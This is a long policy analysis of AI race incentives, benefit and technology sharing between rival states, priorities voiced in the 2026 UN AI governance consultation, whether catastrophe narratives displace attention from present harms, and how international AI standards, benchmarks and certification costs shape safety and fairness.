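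An experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Participants who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round.

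The evidence is fairly weak. The experiment didn't confirm either hypothesis the researchers had registered in advance, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. An unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The experiment also didn't test whether sharing the winnings would have made people more careful, because nobody could share them.

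*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative scenario in which three competing laboratories rush through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they use for capability research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. Removing the contest for the commercial prize closes more than 90 per cent of this gap, or 69 per cent if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent. Both figures would be lower if the laboratories first had to bear the full cost of the danger they create. Competitors could in principle remove the contest by agreeing to split the prize regardless of who finished first.

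But Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the safer pace if each published every capability finding immediately. Armstrong's model seems to imply the reverse, since teams with no lead have no room for safety. The models differ because Armstrong's tied teams can still win by dropping their precautions, while Gan's laboratories can't get ahead when every discovery is public. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some work private. Partial publication might therefore help a rival catch up without removing either side's reason to race.

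The safety of sharing also depends on how much luck affects who wins. In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins, but in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the weaker side sometimes wins. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, so both sides take more care. As luck becomes less important, the model's results approach Δ/e. A leader can therefore share technology more safely early on, when nobody knows which line of research will work, than near the end of a race.

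### Whether the leader uses its lead for safety

In Armstrong's model, the leader always uses its whole lead for safety, because it gains nothing by winning more easily. A large Δ may therefore be less protective than the model suggests. A real leader may prefer to stay further ahead or to sell its products sooner, as the earlier discussion of American policy showed.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without an agreement. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of it. If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is large enough, the leader pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

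So a leader that takes the danger seriously may use its lead well even if it pays its rival nothing. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes such restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They think the results may also apply to the United States and China. If so, letting each side see how advanced the other's unreleased models are might sometimes improve safety more than sharing the profits would.

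Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness can be dangerous when luck has little effect on who wins, because two states that learn they are nearly level cut their precautions sharply. When luck matters more, openness is safer than secrecy because states that learn they are far behind stop taking risks to catch up.

Gan calculates that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all laboratories, because the laboratory's rivals only partly slow down. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the companies to have as much reason to race as before.

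### Promises that the winner could break

A promise to share is least reliable when it matters most, after one side has won. The winner no longer needs its rival to be careful, so it has little selfish reason to share. If both governments expect such promises to be kept only half the time, a mutual promise to share a fifth of the gains is worth only a tenth to each. A winner then expects to keep 0.9 and a loser expects to get 0.6, and the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 instead of 0.8.

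Bova and colleagues are fairly optimistic that firms would keep their pledges. They find that firms rarely want to withdraw from a scheme after learning who is ahead, because withdrawing would restart the race. This finding covers only the period before anyone wins. They also mention that a firm with enormous profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, and nothing in their model forces such a firm to pay.

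Governments face a harder version of the problem because no court can compel them to keep a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, explains why regular payments to a rival could collapse. As the leader pulls further ahead, the rival's threat to resume racing becomes less believable, and eventually the leader can stop paying. The rival foresees this and leaves the deal while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so they may never reach a deal. A single large payment at the start doesn't help, because the rival could take the money and keep racing.

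Stafford and Trager suggest sharing technology instead. Each time the leader makes a discovery, the leader hands over an older one, and in return the rival stops its own research. The lead stays the same size, so the rival could always start racing again if the leader cheated. Their main precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian technology in a similar way. The arrangement can work even if one side can't check on the other, though in fewer circumstances.

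Stafford and Trager's agreement is a clever answer to the problem that sharing capability shrinks Δ, but it may work only for a narrow range of leads. In one of their examples, both sides cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the rival would rather try to win, and with a lead of three, the leader would rather stop sharing. The agreement also ends when the leader reaches transformative AI, which the leader doesn't share. Excluding transformative AI helps make the deal credible, but it is the prize a rival would most want a share of.

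*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests "soft" commitments to share benefits because it considers binding ones technically infeasible for now. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements in general are most stable when the first country to break them gains the least advantage in the race. By that standard, medicines are better to share than advanced chips, because a country that broke the agreement could use the chips to race.

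### Security and money in real rivalries

Sharing the gains from AI can reduce enmity only if the harm from losing the race would be financial. Emery-Xu and colleagues trace enmity to existing hostility and to the damage that losing would do to a state's security. They doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks to build an atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany.

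Suppose China's enmity of 0.5 consists of 0.1 for lost income and 0.4 for fear of attack or coercion. If the United States promised to make up all the lost income, enmity would still be 0.4. With a lead of 0.1, safety would rise only from 0.2 to 0.25. If China received the money early, it might also spend it on chips, which would shrink the lead. To reduce the remaining 0.4, the United States would have to make China feel safer, perhaps by agreeing to weapons limits that both sides could verify.

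The history of nuclear weapons fits this view. American, Soviet and German physicists published important results on nuclear fission in open journals while a bomb still seemed far off. As it came closer, American scientists began to keep their work secret. States may likewise share AI research freely at first and stop once it looks decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe how fear of being behind drove the United States to build missiles. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. American leaders feared military inferiority, and a share of Soviet export earnings would have done little to reassure them.

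But a smaller threat doesn't always bring more caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who says the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. The United States was still fighting Japan, so the threat hadn't disappeared, but large projects can also keep going out of habit. None of these rivals offered the other a share of the winnings, so these cases aren't direct evidence of whether such an offer would have worked.

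### The American case for strategic sharing

The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States should share some benefits of AI because it would get something in return. It describes two kinds of deal. In one, countries that join an American-led coalition adopt safety rules and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities, and the benefits compensate them for following the rules. In the other, the United States shares benefits to protect its own lead, so that it has time for safety work. It might offer China specialised defensive AI if China credibly agreed to stop certain high-risk projects and not to steal American models. It might also offer Taiwan money and protection to secure the supply of chips.

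The essay's main precedent is the Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War and gained stronger allies and new markets. The plan is good evidence that generosity can serve a country's own interests, but weaker evidence that sharing gains makes a race safer, because it strengthened one side of the Cold War and didn't end the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

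Coalition deals look the more promising of the two. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also suggests that sharing technology could persuade countries that aren't at the frontier to sign a treaty. Indonesia, for example, isn't close to building the most powerful AI, so it would give up little by agreeing not to. Such a deal could benefit Indonesians and stop dangerous models from spreading, but it wouldn't give China any less reason to race.

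According to the essay, ordinary benefits would probably not be enough for China. It distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power sharing, which gives the other side new strength or some control over the most advanced models. China might refuse to stop its own programme without power sharing, because the United States could later break its word and keep the technology for itself. In the race model, power sharing addresses the part of enmity that comes from fear. But it could also shrink the American lead, which the second kind of deal is supposed to protect.

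The essay suggests ways to limit the damage, such as offering models one to three generations old, monitoring how people use them, or giving foreign governments a say in how the United States tests its newest systems. Older models resemble the older discoveries in Stafford and Trager's scheme.

The United States could make its promises believable by building a record of keeping smaller ones, putting assets in escrow that it would forfeit if it cheated, and letting an international body inspect both sides. Its June 2026 order against foreign users of Anthropic's models was a poor start to that record.

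The two countries could also move in small steps that either could reverse. China might pause its most advanced work but keep its laboratories, and restart if the United States stopped sharing. This would protect China only while a restart could still succeed. According to the essay, a country approaching an overwhelming advantage may be able to break nearly any commitment with few consequences, and the other may refuse a deal because it expects this. The two governments have a better chance of reaching this kind of agreement while neither is sure of winning.

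## What different groups put first, and whether one concern crowds out another

The UN consultation before the July 2026 meeting in Geneva received more than 1,500 written responses from governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups, many of whom would not be included in negotiations between Washington and Beijing. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first (help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI). Most other groups put safety first.

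### What the UN consultation measured

The announcement gives this order without percentages, so governments may have preferred capacity-building to safety by a wide margin or by a single answer.

The form, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its answer, let each respondent pick up to four of seven themes, so nobody had to choose between safety and capacity-building. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, picked both. The UN probably ranked the themes by how many respondents picked them. If so, a theme could come first without being most respondents' main concern. For example, if eight out of ten organisations picked capacity-building because they wanted it most, and nine picked safety, mainly as something they also supported, safety would rank first.

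The question on the form was about priorities for "active engagement by your entity", which may explain part of the split. A campaign group can press for safety rules, but it can't train civil servants or build data centres as a ministry can.

Respondents also meant different things by safety. CCG, a research centre in Delhi, wanted the UN to look beyond nuclear and biological risks to human rights, democracy and the exploitation of workers who label data for AI systems (CCG 2026). Its support for safety was partly support for distributive justice. Capacity-building also covers both concerns. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the UN scientific panel's report includes a country's ability to govern AI in the AI divide. If a regulator in Lagos learns to test models, Nigeria becomes both safer and more capable.

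The respondents chose themselves, so their answers can't be used to estimate what share of the world's people or organisations hold a view. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the answers came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. This makes it harder to dismiss concern about safety as a preoccupation of rich countries. But without a regional breakdown of each group, it is impossible to tell whether, for example, African civil society puts safety ahead of capacity-building. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and rights groups, reports that Egriselda López, a co-chair of the meeting, acknowledged that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers.

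Governments also disagree with one another. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from the UN's September meetings. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Argentina promised not to regulate in advance and offered tax incentives, which is neither a safety policy nor a plan for sharing. Finland and Norway called for independent testing of frontier models before release, and 22 leaders supported them at the launch.

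Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He objected to a few countries or companies using a slowdown to control access, not to the slowdown itself. Recording only whether a government prioritises safety, capacity-building or both can't capture that position.

### Public worry and public priorities

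Pollsters avoid some of these problems by choosing whom to ask. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This pattern roughly fits the requests for access that came from countries such as Bangladesh. But someone can be excited about AI without having a view on who should pay to spread it. The 32 countries are also only a sixth of the UN's members.

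Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in each. It also cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

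A government can't work out from these answers which policies people want, because a person who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a pause on frontier models, retraining for people who lose their jobs, or stricter rules on chatbots for children. She might also fear extinction but oppose a pause because she fears China more. To find out what people put first, pollsters would have to ask what they would give up, for example whether they would accept new medicines a year later in return for more safety testing.

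A government's priorities can also differ from its citizens' worries. Tanner and colleagues report that the American delegate at the Geneva meeting emphasised adoption and economic growth, but Americans may have other concerns. The same may be true in countries whose governments put capacity-building first.

Experts don't agree on a single danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a panel of 272 specialists which three of 24 risks concerned them most for the years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power, chosen by 23.5 per cent. If the choices had been spread evenly, 12.5 per cent would have chosen each risk. The rankings also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth when experts rated how severe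 each risk was.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

In 2023, before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* examines the editorial and quotes its claim that fearmongering about existential risks is "not constructive". If such critics are right, attention to extinction takes attention away from biased algorithms and lost jobs, and perhaps also from countries that AI leaves behind.

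Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether one concern crowds out another in individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

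The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
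|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is negative. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent standard, about three would appear to be confirmed by chance even if all were false. After a correction for this, the fall of 0.42 is just short of statistical significance, and only the February rise of 0.18 is significant.

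The June experiment was larger, and each participant rated every kind of outcome instead of one, so its estimate of +0.11 deserves more weight. Its published p-value implies a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect among Americans but not with one as large as the fall in May. Half of the May participants were British, and people in the two countries may also respond differently.

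Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming news, and the experiments didn't measure whether people became less willing to share AI's benefits with poorer countries.

### Agendas, budgets and staff time

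A survey respondent can rate one danger higher without rating another lower, but a minister with ten officials can't assign all ten to both bioweapons and unfair welfare algorithms. Few people set agendas, so a handful of advisers who became preoccupied with extinction could redirect a ministry's work while public opinion stayed the same.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against one concern distracting individuals from another, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

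Researchers would need to know how many people worked on each problem, and how many would have done so otherwise, to show crowding out. Suppose a ministry has 18 officials working on present harms and two on catastrophic risks. After a summit it doubles its staff, and now 22 work on present harms and 18 on catastrophic risks. The share working on present harms falls from 90 to 55 per cent, but their number rises by four. Work on present harms has been crowded out only if the ministry would otherwise have hired more than four people for it. If the ministry had instead moved 16 of its existing officials from present harms to catastrophic risks, work on present harms would clearly have been crowded out, with only two officials left on it.

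Concern about catastrophe doesn't seem to have crowded other issues off the UN's recent agenda. The Geneva meeting gave a plenary session to each of its four themes, and only one was mainly about safety. The scientific panel's report covers jobs, human rights and child safety, although the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, is well known for warning about catastrophic risks. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's next briefs will cover the environment and child safety. But the UN is an easy test, because so many of its members want to discuss development. A national security agency or a private foundation might behave differently.

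There is even less evidence on budgets. In July the UN was planning a fund to narrow the AI divide, but Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, could not tell reporters how large it would be, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Although many governments had made the divide their first priority, there was not yet a funding figure to compare with spending on safety.

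Some critics think talk of catastrophe distracts institutions from present harms by making AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment and strengthens the companies that cause those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests, more simply, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then led to more fear. It accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves. That is a real danger, but executives can do this without talk of extinction, by appealing to the race with China.

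### Whether talk of development displaces safety

Aneja and Gupta make nearly the opposite complaint, criticising the Geneva meeting for assuming that more access to AI is always desirable and for placing opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights. The United Nations did list the themes in that order, with safety third and human rights fourth, although safety was the first item in the General Assembly resolution that set up the meeting. The order is weak evidence of what the organisers valued, especially since every theme got its own session.

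Their stronger point is that governments that treat lack of access as the main problem may not ask who profits when AI spreads, or whether it helps in a particular development project. A ministry could report that 10,000 teachers had received AI tools without checking whether their pupils had learned more. This concern is about distribution as well as safety.

The speeches in Geneva give the critics some support. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, the main diplomatic coalition of developing countries. But Japan, a rich country, didn't mention them either, while Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law, so talk of development can't be the only reason for the omission. The chairs' summary, as outlined by the UN Innovation Network, also doesn't list safety separately among its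 four areas of agreement, though it mentions weighing risks and protecting children.

EJIL: Talk! suggests that access was also emphasized because it was the only recurring theme on which the meeting might produce commitments. If governments couldn't have agreed on safety anyway, the time they spent on access did little to set back safety.

Supporters of an emphasis on development can also cite what the UN has since heard about risk. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July at which several participants thought the scientific panel had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Rein Tammsaar, López's co-chair, said that risks versus opportunities had been "a huge issue" from the start, and that governments had to manage the risks without stopping innovation. He didn't explain what they should do when they can't do both in a particular decision.

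In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions ask states to treat AI governance as a human rights issue, not only a developmental one, and to go beyond technical safety. They also want states to help poorer countries build their own data sets, and to restrict or ban both mass surveillance and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from biological or nuclear weapons. Campaigners can hold all these concerns at once, but listing demands, like giving high scores in a survey, doesn't require them to rank their concerns.

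The UN's planned fund will be a better test of the critics' claim than the order of a conference programme. If the fund pays for chips and cloud computing but not for people who can check whether the resulting systems are safe, the critics will have much stronger evidence.

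## How technical standards settle the balance between the three

People who check whether an AI system is safe usually check it against a technical standard, which is an agreed and generally voluntary specification. Committees made up largely of engineers write these standards with little public attention, but some of their choices are political. For example, if a committee decides that medical chatbots should be tested only in English and Chinese, the test won't protect patients who use them in other languages.

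Governments that want their country to lead in AI care about standards too. A company whose methods become the standard doesn't have to redesign its products, while its foreign competitors may have to change theirs. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets standards can strengthen its technological leadership and give its companies an edge in global markets.

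### The bodies that write AI standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up the main international committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), in 2017. Countries take part through their national standards bodies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), counts 48 participating members. ITU itself has 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a private body with a long history in the United States, works through engineers and companies instead of national delegations.

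In Europe, a committee called CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally cites one of these standards, regulators presume that a system built to it meets the matching legal requirements. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show in another way that its system meets those requirements.

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed and refocused the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, the department told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems and to test models for national security risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. These tasks cover both safety and competition, but the announcement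 didn't ask CAISI to help poorer countries take part in setting standards.

In November 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed 17 leadership posts in SC 42 and its working groups. Americans held three, including the chair, and a Chinese expert held one. South Africa was the only other developing country with a post, as joint leader of a group that SC 42 shares with ISO's committee on language.

A year later, Chinese experts led the working group on computational methods and the one on data, which an American had led before. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), written for European standards bodies, adds that more than 100 Chinese experts had registered with SC 42. They had led six published standards and were leading five more. But according to ISO, an American will chair the committee until the end of 2027, and the American National Standards Institute runs its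 secretariat.

China's role in setting standards has long been growing. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that it took part in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, when only Britain and Germany took part in more. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) found that the United States still held at least half the votes in 11 of the 39 standards bodies it examined, and that China was far from over-represented for the size of its economy. Counts of posts can exaggerate influence, because the leader of a working group runs its meetings and helps judge when members agree, but can't outvote them.

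### From proposal to ballot

An ISO standard begins when someone, often a national standards body, proposes a topic and the committee votes on whether to take it up. Under ISO's rules, a proposal to a committee as large as SC 42 needs two-thirds of the votes and at least five countries willing to supply experts. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2023, SC 42 agreed to hold such ballots on human oversight of AI, on ethical concerns and on the use of AI in safety equipment. It also approved early work on lightweight models, which might help people with little computing power.

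Because every project needs experts, a topic is more likely to succeed if companies in several countries will pay their staff to work on it. In 2025 the World Bank and ISO surveyed 116 national standards bodies. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* reports that in richer countries, requests from industry mostly decided which committees a body joined. Proposals from civil society mattered to 29 per cent of the bodies in high-income countries and to none in low-income ones. A farmers' union in Malawi that wanted a standard for crop advice in Chichewa would probably have to persuade its government first.

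Working groups then draft the text and make most of the detailed choices. The survey shows how unequal attendance is across all ISO work, of which AI is a small part. The medians in brackets describe a typical country better than the averages, because a few very active countries raise the averages.

| Country income group | Committees joined, average (median) | Delegates sent to plenary meetings, average (median) |
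|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 (3) | 9 (1) |
| Lower-middle | 41 (5) | 14 (3) |
| Upper-middle | 125 (48) | 65 (5) |
| High | 228 (70) | 525 (58) |

Only 13 of the 24 low-income members answered, and those that didn't may be even less active. The gap is especially wide in ISO's committees on information technology and related fields, where low-income countries make up 1.4 per cent of the participating countries and high-income countries make up 85.8 per cent.

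About half of the delegates from low-income countries work for their national standards body, while most of those from high-income countries work for companies. A Malawian official can explain what her country needs, but she may find it hard to argue with a Google engineer about how to measure a model's robustness.

Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) wrote in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* that all countries need to be included and helped to build their capacity. Some of that help exists. CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026) mentions ISO grants for delegates from developing countries, partnerships between richer and poorer standards bodies, and online meetings that save on travel.

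Cheaper travel isn't enough to broaden participation in standards bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core standards, lets anyone join and makes decisions by email, but 80 per cent of its participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America. Regular participants spend about nine hours a week on the work, and the organisation estimates that they need 15 to 20 years to understand its processes well. Paying an engineer in Malawi for nine hours a week would probably give her country more influence than paying for her flight to one meeting.

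Whoever writes the first draft of a standard has an advantage, because everyone else has to argue for changes. ANSI (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, is testing "zero drafts". It collects comments and prepares a text before the formal process starts, so that a committee can agree sooner. This could help safety standards keep up with the technology, but it could also give American proposals an early advantage.

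China leads the work on SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI. Experts from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud contribute to it and are also the main drafters of a proposed Chinese standard on the same subject. According to SESEC's account of a December 2025 meeting, many Chinese experts wanted to publish their national version first, both to get early safety rules in place and to gain a first-mover advantage.

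International committees work slowly, and ISO's information technology standards take an average of 2.3 years. At the rate the UN's scientific panel reported, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle would grow roughly 15 to 120 times in that period, so a safety test could be out of date by the time it was published. Including poor countries accounts for little of the delay. Each additional participating country is associated with about three more days of work, so 20 more countries might add two months.

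Near the end, ISO's members vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 48 countries voted, 13 could block it. Developing countries that voted together could therefore block a standard much more easily than write one that suited them.

### What a benchmark tests

A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing AI models. In March 2025 the ITU approved F.748.44, a recommendation (its word for a standard) on benchmarks for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. Approval came 51 days after a study group put forward the text, which its members had already drafted.

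ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) lists six requirements: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. None is specifically about whether a model would help someone make a weapon, or how well it works in different languages. Testers could follow the recommendation with or without including such questions. ITU's stated purpose for the benchmark is mostly commercial, to help companies improve their models and buyers choose between them. A companion standard adds security and real-world applicability, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*.

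At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, an international initiative led by the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology began turning F.748.44 into a working test system. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that supporters call the system global public infrastructure for AI evaluation, and points out that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy.

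Both views have some merit. A regulator in Lagos could use a free test system to check a seller's claims without building a laboratory. But she would depend on the tests its leaders chose, and they might choose tasks that suit Chinese models. The academy has run its own AI safety benchmark in China since April 2024, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so it could add more safety tests if the other members agreed.

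The choice of languages in a benchmark affects both fairness and safety. A model might follow its safety rules 98 per cent of the time in English, 95 per cent in Chinese and 60 per cent in Swahili. If half of the benchmark's questions are in English, 45 per cent in Chinese and 5 per cent in Swahili, the model scores about 95 per cent overall. It would pass a test that required 90 per cent, although it often failed Swahili speakers. Someone in London who wanted dangerous instructions could also get them more easily by translating the request into Swahili. A rule that required 90 per cent in every language would catch the problem.

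Governments have started to test how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. Kenya took part alongside Canada, France, South Korea and the EU. Native speakers and local knowledge are useful for this kind of testing, so Kenya could contribute without building its own frontier model.

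### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

A legislature can make a standard compulsory by referring to it in a law, and regulators can use a voluntary standard to fill in the details of existing rules. In December 2025 China published three voluntary standards for large AI models, covering general requirements, testing and service quality. They support existing Chinese regulations on generative AI and AI-altered content. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop the first two, so Chinese companies had far more influence over tests that all their competitors may have to pass.

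Buyers can have a similar effect without any new law. If a health ministry buys only certified diagnostic tools, every company that wants the contract has to get its tools certified. Investors may want certification too. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, told Stokel-Walker that linked international standards give a company credibility and access to markets, and make it "more bankable".

### What certification costs and who may certify

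Conformity assessment is the testing, audit or certification that shows a product meets a standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $500,000 for any AI system. A firm with yearly revenue of $5 million would spend 10 per cent of it on the assessment, while a firm with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.01 per cent. If the smaller firm had a 15 per cent profit margin before the assessment, it would lose two-thirds of its profit. If three countries each required their own assessment, the smaller firm would pay $1.5 million, or 30 per cent of its revenue, to sell in all of them.

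Such costs are plausible. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* estimates that complying with standards and getting certified can cost a firm in a low- or middle-income country up to $425,000, though that estimate covers products of every kind.

Companies also need qualified auditors to assess them. Ethiopia has more people than Germany but fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards, while Germany has 12,000. An Ethiopian company might therefore have to pay for a foreign auditor's time and travel, and the auditor might not be able to read the product's Amharic output.

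### Making assessment cheaper without making AI less safe

It makes more sense to vary the assessment by what a system can do and where people will use it than to exempt small firms. An exemption is the simplest way to help those firms, but with AI it would be dangerous, because a company of five people can retrain an open-weight model to help with weapons.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 apps that identify crop diseases have a serious fault. A full assessment costs $500,000 per app and finds 90 per cent of the faults, while a light one costs $50,000 and finds half. Using the light assessment would save developers $450 million but miss ten faulty apps instead of two. That may be a good trade-off for crop apps, because farmers would notice some of the mistakes and developers could correct them, but it would be a terrible one for models that can design viruses.

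Regulators could also keep the full assessment for every firm and split the cost among them in proportion to revenue. If the $5 million firm and the $5 billion firm shared the $1 million cost of assessing both this way, the smaller would pay about $1,000 and the larger about $999,000, which is still only 0.02 per cent of the larger firm's revenue. Collecting the money would be difficult, especially when the two firms are in different countries. An assessor that got nearly all its income from one company might also hesitate to fail it.

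Several countries could share a testing laboratory, as the World Bank recommends for testing in general. If ten African governments split the cost of a $20 million laboratory equally, each would pay $2 million. A shared laboratory could also make AI safer, because it could hire speakers of Amharic, Yoruba and Swahili, whom a foreign assessor might not have. If it tested models for biological misuse, though, it would hold dangerous information and need strong security.

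With mutual recognition, each country accepts the others' test results, so a firm selling in three countries pays $500,000 for testing instead of $1.5 million. But developers may choose the most lenient assessor. If assessors in two countries find 90 per cent of faults and those in the third find 50 per cent, a developer that wants to hide faults will have its system tested in the third country and then sell it in all three.

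Governments can reduce this risk by recognising only competent assessors and retesting some products after they go on sale. But strict conditions might exclude most assessors in Ethiopia. German companies would then save money on foreign tests, while Ethiopian companies would still have to pay foreign auditors. If richer countries want mutual recognition to be safe and fair, they will probably have to help poorer countries pay for competent assessors.

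### What the WTO agreement allows

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* limits how its members may use standards and compulsory product rules. Under Article 2.2, a rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks if that objective isn't met. The article names several such objectives:

- national security requirements
- preventing deceptive practices
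- protecting human health or safety
- protecting animal or plant life or health
- protecting the environment

Safety is therefore explicitly on the list. A government that puts competition first can appeal to national security, but it can't simply cite its wish for a technological lead or higher sales. The article doesn't mention fair distribution, but its list is open because it begins with "inter alia" (among other things). A government could therefore still argue that fairness justifies a rule requiring AI products to work in local languages.

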